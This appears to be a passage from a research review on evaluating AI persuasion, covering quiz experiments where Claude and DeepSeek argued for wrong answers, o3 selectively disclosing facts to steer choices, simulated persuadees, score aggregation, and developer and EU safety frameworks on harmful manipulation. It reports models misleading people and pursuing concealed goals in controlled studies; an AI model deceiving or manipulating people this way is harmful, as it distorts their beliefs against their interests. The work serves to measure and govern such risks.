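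The data don't show clearly which of the two models is more persuasive. For wrong answers, Claude's lead over the humans was 3.8 points larger than DeepSeek's, a difference of only about one standard error. DeepSeek reduced accuracy more, but on a partly different set of questions. Liu and colleagues point out that they did not randomly assign people to one model or the other.

Length alone doesn't explain the models' results either. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and DeepSeek 51, compared with 14 for the humans, but DeepSeek wasn't significantly more persuasive than the humans overall.

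### Repeated conversations

The models became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the humans did not. In a linear fit, Claude led the humans by about 13 points on the first question, and its lead shrank by about 1 point per question, to about 4 points on the tenth. DeepSeek's lead started at about 7 points and shrank by 0.8 points per question, so it was about as persuasive as the humans by the tenth.

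Most of the decline came when the models argued for wrong answers. In those cases, the share of people who followed Claude fell by 1.6 percentage points with each question, or about 14 points over the whole quiz. When Claude argued for right answers, the share fell by 0.45 points per question, which could be due to chance. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, with declines of 1.3 and 0.4 points per question.

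Quiz takers may have learned to distrust a partner that had tried to mislead them. To check, Liu and colleagues looked for cases where someone remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. Afterward, the share who followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, and the share who followed DeepSeek from 67.0% to 57.4%. The share who followed human persuaders hardly changed (60.0% to 59.1%).

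Something about the models' messages seems to have made people more suspicious, although this analysis was exploratory. People who catch a persuader out probably know more and are harder to persuade anyway, which could produce a drop without any learning, but the same should then be true of people who caught out a human persuader.

A test of concealed goals or falsehood that uses a single conversation can therefore overstate how persuasive a model would be with the same person over time. Claude's lead was 13 points on the first question but averaged 7.6 points over ten questions. The ranking of two models could also reverse between the first conversation and the tenth if people lose trust in one of them faster.

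### A scripted persuadee

Some researchers replace the person being persuaded with a computer program, which gives them full control over the information and preferences it is given. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether results from such a program carry over to people. It compared human persuaders with o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 and trained to reason before answering.

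The researchers wanted to measure planning theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone knows and wants and then plan what to tell them. The persuader had to get the persuadee to choose a particular policy proposal out of three. The persuadee didn't know four of the nine facts about the proposals. Two of those four would make the persuader's proposal look best to the persuadee, but all four together would make a different proposal look best, so the persuader had to reveal only the two helpful facts.

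Persuaders could see what the persuadee knew and preferred in the revealed condition, but had to ask or infer it in the hidden condition. The scripted persuadee answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and it changed its choice only when new facts gave it a reason to.

A persuader who revealed facts at random would rarely succeed. If it made n random disclosures, possibly repeating some, its chance of success would be

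P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the probability of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the probability that both helpful facts come up among the remaining seven. More disclosures lower the first probability but raise the second. The chance of success is highest with six disclosures, at 7.5%.

The first experiment used the scripted persuadee. In the second, people took its place and earned money for choosing according to preferences the researchers had assigned. In the third, people used their own preferences. The table gives the percentage of games in which the persuadee chose the persuader's proposal.

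| Persuadee | Hidden, o3 | Hidden, humans | Revealed, o3 | Revealed, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | 6 | 29 | 65 | 22 |
| Person with assigned preferences | 51 | 34 | 66 | 35 |
| Person with their own preferences | 43 | 37 | 94 | 54 |

With the scripted persuadee, o3 was much better than humans when it could see what the persuadee knew and wanted, but no better than chance when it couldn't. Humans did about as well either way. When this information was hidden, humans asked more questions than o3 (6.1 per game versus 4.7) and revealed fewer facts (2.5 versus 5.3). Revealing more facts made o3 more likely to reveal one that worked against it.

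With real people, o3's disadvantage in the hidden condition disappeared. It was 17 points ahead of humans in the second experiment and 6 ahead in the third. Neither lead was significant, but the second experiment had only 43 and 44 games in this condition, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 30 points or more. There is much better evidence that the comparison changed between experiments. From the first to the second, the difference between o3 and humans shifted by 40 points in o3's favor, which is about 3.6 standard errors, or somewhat fewer because people played several games each.

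In the revealed condition, o3 was significantly ahead of humans in all three experiments. The 94% comes from only 18 games, and the researchers excluded more than half the games in the third experiment, mostly because the persuadee's first choice didn't match the preferences inferred from a survey. But o3's lead in this condition remained significant when they relaxed the exclusions.

Moore and colleagues also calculated what the scripted persuadee, a program, would have chosen given the same conversations. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, o3 persuaded 51% of people and humans persuaded 34%, but each would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. Results from the program alone would therefore have shown no difference between o3 and humans.

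Judged by the preferences they had been given, people almost never chose worse than the program would have, and in 19% of games they chose better. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, while people could switch to the one the persuader wanted. People also volunteered information, so the persuader had less need to ask. In the third experiment, they could change their minds about what they wanted.

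The scripted persuadee is still useful for its original purpose, because it isolates an ability that ordinary conversations don't require. But a ranking based on that ability poorly predicted who persuaded real people.

### When both sides are models

Another option is to have a second language model play the persuadee. In OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay tests, one model tries to get another to hand over money or say a particular word. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) lists simulated conversation partners as one of the usual ways to measure persuasion, along with human experts and models trained to score arguments. Simulated persuadees are cheap and don't tire, and researchers can use them to test every new model on the day it is finished. Researchers can also use them to test harmful persuasion without deceiving anyone.

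These advantages matter only if the models that are best at persuading another model are also best at persuading people. A persuader could score well by exploiting quirks of the model it is talking to. Running thousands of conversations makes the score precise for that model but doesn't reduce this problem.

There is evidence that ordinary simulated persuadees change their minds differently from people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares how the beliefs of both change over a conversation. Language models that were only instructed to act as the persuadee scored 64 for similarity to people, compared with 80 for a human reference. A simulated persuadee that explicitly tracked its beliefs, updating them with a probabilistic model after each message, scored 81. This is encouraging, but a simulation whose beliefs change realistically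 could still rank persuaders incorrectly.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, suggest one reason for the mismatch. They had language models play a court that hears evidence from historical trials in London. Without special instructions, the larger models roughly followed Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to update a probability, whereas earlier research shows that people depart from it systematically. One common description of how people update is

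new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule sets α and β to 1. A β below 1 means someone reacts too little to evidence, and an α below 1 means they give too little weight to their prior belief.

Such differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose one persuader makes an argument of strength 4 followed by one of strength 1.5, and another makes arguments of strength 1.5 and then 3. In both cases the persuadee starts out 50% confident in the claim. A Bayesian persuadee ends up at 86% with the first persuader and 82% with the second. A persuadee with α at 0.5 partly forgets the first argument before hearing the second, and ends up at 75% with the first persuader and 79% with the second.

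Cheng and colleagues found that training small models to persuade a variety of simulated decision-makers, rather than only Bayesian ones, increased the average change in belief by 2.5% to 12%. Some of that improvement carried over when the models tried to persuade GPT-5-mini, which hadn't been programmed to follow a particular rule. But GPT-5-mini is also a language model, so this isn't evidence that the trained models became better at persuading people.

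Researchers sometimes check a simulation by testing whether it reproduces a known pattern. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) describes a check of this kind, in which one model tries to persuade another and both are assigned personalities. People are more easily persuaded by those who resemble them, so a larger effect between similar personalities would be some evidence that the simulation is realistic. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about how similar people influence each other, so a simulation could reproduce this pattern and still rank persuaders wrongly.

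Models may be better at judging how persuasive a message is than at standing in for the person being persuaded. Jones and Bergen cite one study in which models' judgements of persuasiveness correlated fairly well with people's. That supports using models to score messages, but their scores have the same weakness as human ratings of perceived persuasiveness.

To validate a simulated persuadee, researchers need to measure the same persuaders' effects on people and on the simulation, using the same task and instructions. If the true correlation between the two sets of effects were 0.8 and sampling error were negligible, about ten models would be enough to detect it with 80% power. With samples as small as those in the Gemma 2 tests, researchers would need more models. The result would apply only to the task tested, since a simulation that ranks models correctly on donations could still rank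 them wrongly on false beliefs.

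## Whether one score can rank models

As in the *Gemma 2* tests, the same models can rank differently on different tasks. Developers could still combine several results into one score, usually a weighted average:

score of model m = w₁ × result on task 1 + w₂ × result on task 2 + w₃ × result on task 3

The weights add up to 1 and set how much each task counts.

### Arguments for a single score

A developer has to decide whether to release a model. If it has ten test results, it needs a rule for which combinations are acceptable. A simple rule is a weighted average with a threshold. Without a written rule, people weigh the results in their heads and can easily give the least weight to whichever test the model failed.

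The tasks may also require many of the same skills. To win someone's trust, hide an aim or defend a false claim, a model has to write fluently, follow what the other person has said and answer objections. A model that is better at all of these should tend to do better on every task, and a single score would measure that shared ability.

An average would also be more reliable than any one result. Suppose that a share R of the variation between models on each task comes from the shared ability, and that the rest is chance. In an average of k such tasks, the share that comes from the shared ability is given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

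reliability of the average = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

If R is 0.5, using three tasks gives 0.75 and using nine gives 0.9. A developer could therefore run several small tests instead of one very large test.

### Arguments against a single score

The formula treats all variation not explained by the shared ability as noise, but some of it may reflect real differences in what models are good at. One model could be poor at engaging conversation but excellent at spreading falsehoods, while another is mediocre at both. The two could have the same average score, although only the first would be very useful for a disinformation campaign.

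The tasks also involve different harms. A charming model may do no harm, whereas one that convinces people of a false polling date could stop them from voting. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which comes from undermining someone's reasoning even if the attempt fails, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the person comes to believe or do something against their own interests. Experiments can't establish how many failed attempts are as bad as one success, so choosing weights to combine the two is partly a moral judgement.

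The tasks also use different scales, percentages and pounds. Researchers can convert these to a common scale, but the ranking may then depend on the conversion method.

King reports that Gemini 3 Pro's success in one domain did not predict its success in another. This is a good reason to test each domain, but not necessarily evidence against a single score. Other models might also do better in finance than in health, leaving the order of the models the same in both.

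### Evidence that would justify one

Researchers can use factor analysis to test whether a shared ability, or common factor, lies behind several results. In its simplest form,

result of model m on task t = average for task t + λₜ × ability of model m + specific part + error

The loading λₜ measures how strongly the task depends on the shared ability. The specific part is how much better or worse the model does on that task for reasons unrelated to the other tasks. If results and ability are both measured in standard deviations, the correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings. For example, three tasks with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would have pairwise correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42.

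The results have to be reliable before such an analysis means much. To check this, researchers can split the participants and issues in half, score every model on each half and correlate the two sets of scores. If the correlation is weak, the task's scores are unlikely to predict results on another task.

The tasks must then correlate positively across many models. Three tasks have three correlations and three loadings, so one factor can usually fit positive correlations exactly, and a good fit is not evidence that the tasks share a single factor. Four tasks have six correlations but only four loadings, so one factor can fail to fit. It would fail, for example, if rapport correlated strongly with donations, and concealed goals with falsehood, but the two pairs were barely related.

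Scores on different tasks could also correlate positively for reasons other than persuasive ability. Newer models are better than older ones at most things, and a model that refuses to persuade will score low on every task. Suppose scores on two tasks correlate at 0.8 among models released over several years, because shared ability accounts for 80% of the variation in each. Among models released in the same year, the standard deviation of ability might be only half as large. The variance due to ability would then fall from 0.8 to 0.2, while the remaining variance stayed at 0.2, so the correlation would drop to 0.5. A score that easily separates new models from much older ones could therefore be a poor way to rank models released in the same year.

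The most convincing evidence for a single score would be accurate predictions on new tasks. Researchers would estimate the common factor from some tasks and use it to predict how models rank on a task they had left out. They should compare this with a prediction from a benchmark of general ability, because there would be little need for a separate persuasion score if the benchmark did just as well. They should also test the prediction on models from developers they had left out, because successive models from one developer are too alike to count as independent evidence.

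### Why four models aren't enough

Across four models, an observed correlation of 0.9 between two tasks has a 95% interval from −0.45 to almost 1, using the same conversion as for the petition results. To detect a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power, researchers need about 29 models, and more if the scores are noisy. The experiments described earlier with the most models had 19 and 24, but measured only political persuasion. *Gemma 2* covers four kinds of task but only four models.

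Disagreement between small, noisy tests isn't strong evidence against a common factor, though. Suppose that a single ability fully determined how persuasive models are, but that half the variation in each task's results was sampling error. Two tasks would then correlate at 0.5. If the results follow bell curves, the probability that both tasks put two given models in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

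where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. With r at 0.5, the probability is 67%. Four models form six pairs, so on average the two tasks would disagree about two of them. Even with a reliability of 0.8, they would disagree about one pair in five.

Some reversals are probably too large to be noise, such as the one between Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra on opening links and looking up information. They are evidence that a single ability doesn't fully determine the results, but a common factor could still matter alongside task-specific abilities.

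### An invented example

The table below gives invented scores for three models, A, B and C, on three tasks. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means more persuasive. The last three columns give each model's weighted average when the falsehood task counts for 10%, a third or 60% of the total and the other two tasks share the rest equally.

| Model | Rapport | Concealed goals | Falsehood | Average, falsehood 10% | Average, falsehood one third | Average, falsehood 60% |
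|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 50 | 59.0 | **56.7** | 54.0 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 20 | **60.5** | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| C | 30 | 55 | 70 | 45.3 | 51.7 | **59.0** |

B ranks first if falsehood has a weight below about 14%, A if the weight is between 14% and 47%, and C if it is above 47%. Someone who sets the weights after seeing the results can therefore decide which one ranks first.

Equal weights don't remove the problem, because rescaling a task also changes how much it counts. One common method gives the best model on each task 100 and the worst 0, and places the others proportionally in between. With equal weights, A and B then tie at 53.3 and C gets 50. If the researchers add a fourth model, D, with results of 40, 10 and 30, its low score on concealed goals raises the rescaled scores of A and C on that task. A's average rises to 70 and C's to 58.3, while B's stays at 53.3, so C now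 ranks above B even though their original results haven't changed.

Ranking the models on each task avoids the need for a common scale. The order is ABC on rapport, BCA on concealed goals and CAB on falsehood. Suppose we compare the models in pairs, and the one that does better on more tasks wins. A beats B on rapport and falsehood, B beats C on rapport and concealed goals, and C beats A on concealed goals and falsehood. Every model loses to one of the others, so there is no overall winner. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for elections in the 18th century. Averaging the ranks gives a three-way tie, because each model comes first, second and third once.

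If the rankings of three models on three tasks were random, a cycle like this would occur one time in 18, and it is rarer when the tasks are positively related. On the three concealed-goal actions in *Gemma 2*, majority comparison does give a winner, Gemini 1.5 Pro, although it came first on only one of them. But no method that uses only rankings avoids all such problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a method always ranks three or more options consistently, follows any unanimous preference and compares two options without regard to the others, a single voter (here, a single task) must decide every comparison.

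### Other ways to use several results

A developer can publish the result of every test with its margin of error. This is useful when readers have different concerns, since an election authority may care most about falsehood and a bank about hidden goals. It also helps a safety team decide which weakness to work on. However, it doesn't settle whether to release the model, and people can emphasise whichever results suit them.

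For a release decision, a model's highest score on any dangerous task is often more useful than its average. A model may need only one dangerous ability to cause harm, and being poor at rapport doesn't make it safer when it argues for falsehoods. Since the same score can be harmless on one task and dangerous on another, developers can divide each score by the level they consider dangerous for that task. If those levels were 90, 80 and 60 in the example, C would exceed the limit on falsehood (70/60, or 1.17), even though its equally weighted average on the original scores was lower than A's. The highest ratios for A and B would be 0.89 and 0.88.

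If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. This may be acceptable if a high score leads to a larger follow-up test rather than an automatic ban.

One model dominates another if it scores higher on every task. Its weighted average is then higher for any positive weights, so there is no need to agree on the weights. Dominance is useful for comparing a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. But often no model dominates another, as in the example. If tasks were unrelated, one of two models would dominate the other 25% of the time with three tasks and only 0.2% of the time with ten. With three tasks, one of two identical models would also appear to dominate the other a quarter of the time by chance. In *Gemma 2*, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemma 2 27B on all three concealed-goal actions, but by only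 2, 3 and 6 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Weights fixed in advance make sense for a specific threat. An authority deciding which model to restrict before an election might give falsehood 60% of the weight, which would single out C. It could base the weights on how many people would face each kind of persuasion attempt and how much harm each successful attempt would do.

But adding scores is wrong for some threats. A scammer has to keep a victim talking and then get them to act, so failing at either stage means failing overall. If 80% of people keep talking to A and 40% of those then act, A succeeds with 32% of people. Multiplying the other models' rapport and concealed-goal scores in the same way gives success rates of 42% for B and about 17% for C.

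### What developers and regulators require

Official documents on AI safety are mostly about whether a model could cause severe harm, not which model is most persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues point out that causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical, so they use minor losses as a proxy. Someone therefore has to judge how a score from such an experiment relates to severe harm outside it.

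Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still labels the threshold exploratory in the version published in April 2026. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. None of the control groups described earlier matches that world exactly, because a campaign without AI might hire canvassers, send leaflets or do nothing.

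Google requires "early warning evaluations" before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It also sets alert thresholds, which can draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. For manipulation, it doesn't specify a number of attitude points, a task or a formula for combining tasks. But an attitude survey alone wouldn't be enough, because the definition includes behaviour. The reference to identified contexts also fits separate results for each context better than an overall average.

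When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level. Google may then add safeguards, or adjust the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from that level. A high score therefore starts a review without deciding its outcome. Comparisons between models can matter later, because Google also considers whether other public models have the same capability with weaker safeguards.

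In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated persuasion risk from low to critical, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), removed persuasion. It tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks do not fit these criteria and that many of them need solutions at the level of society.

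OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework therefore does not require OpenAI to measure persuasion before releasing a model. For the risks it still tracks, OpenAI runs automated tests with thresholds set in advance.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a research category. OpenAI uses those categories for potentially severe risks that don't yet meet its criteria, including some it can't yet measure rigorously. The objection is strong if OpenAI dropped persuasion mainly because it was hard to measure, but weaker if OpenAI thinks persuasion couldn't cause severe harm. OpenAI cites its definition of severe harm but doesn't explain which of the five criteria persuasion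 fails.

OpenAI hasn't dropped persuasion from all its safety documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation among its risk tiers, alongside cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework may also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August, prompted by cybersecurity rather than persuasion. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework to its newest model, according to its *Path to Astra*.

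The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

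Signatories to the Code have to run state-of-the-art evaluations and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". They must also define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, with a safety margin and at least one tier that the model has not reached. The evaluations must be valid and reproducible, and must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as a likely misuser could, which for persuasion probably means trying several prompts. In most cases, independent evaluators must test the model too. The Code doesn't require a particular persuasion task or a single score, so signatories could base their tiers on an average, a maximum or a profile of scores if they can justify the choice.

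The Code also has a rule that resembles dominance. Signatories can skip the independent evaluation if a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model whose risks they already consider acceptable. One condition is that the model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the general and risk-specific benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Signatories can, however, disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.

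This would be expensive to show with human participants. Suppose a new model is as persuasive as an older one, and a developer wants to show that it is at most 1 point more persuasive. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 4,950 people per model for 80% power. With three independent tasks, the new model would pass all three 51% of the time (0.8³), and raising this to 80% would take about 7,700 people per model on each task. The Code calls for light-weight benchmarks here, so developers are more likely to use automated tests such as simulated persuadees, which may rank models differently than tests on people would.
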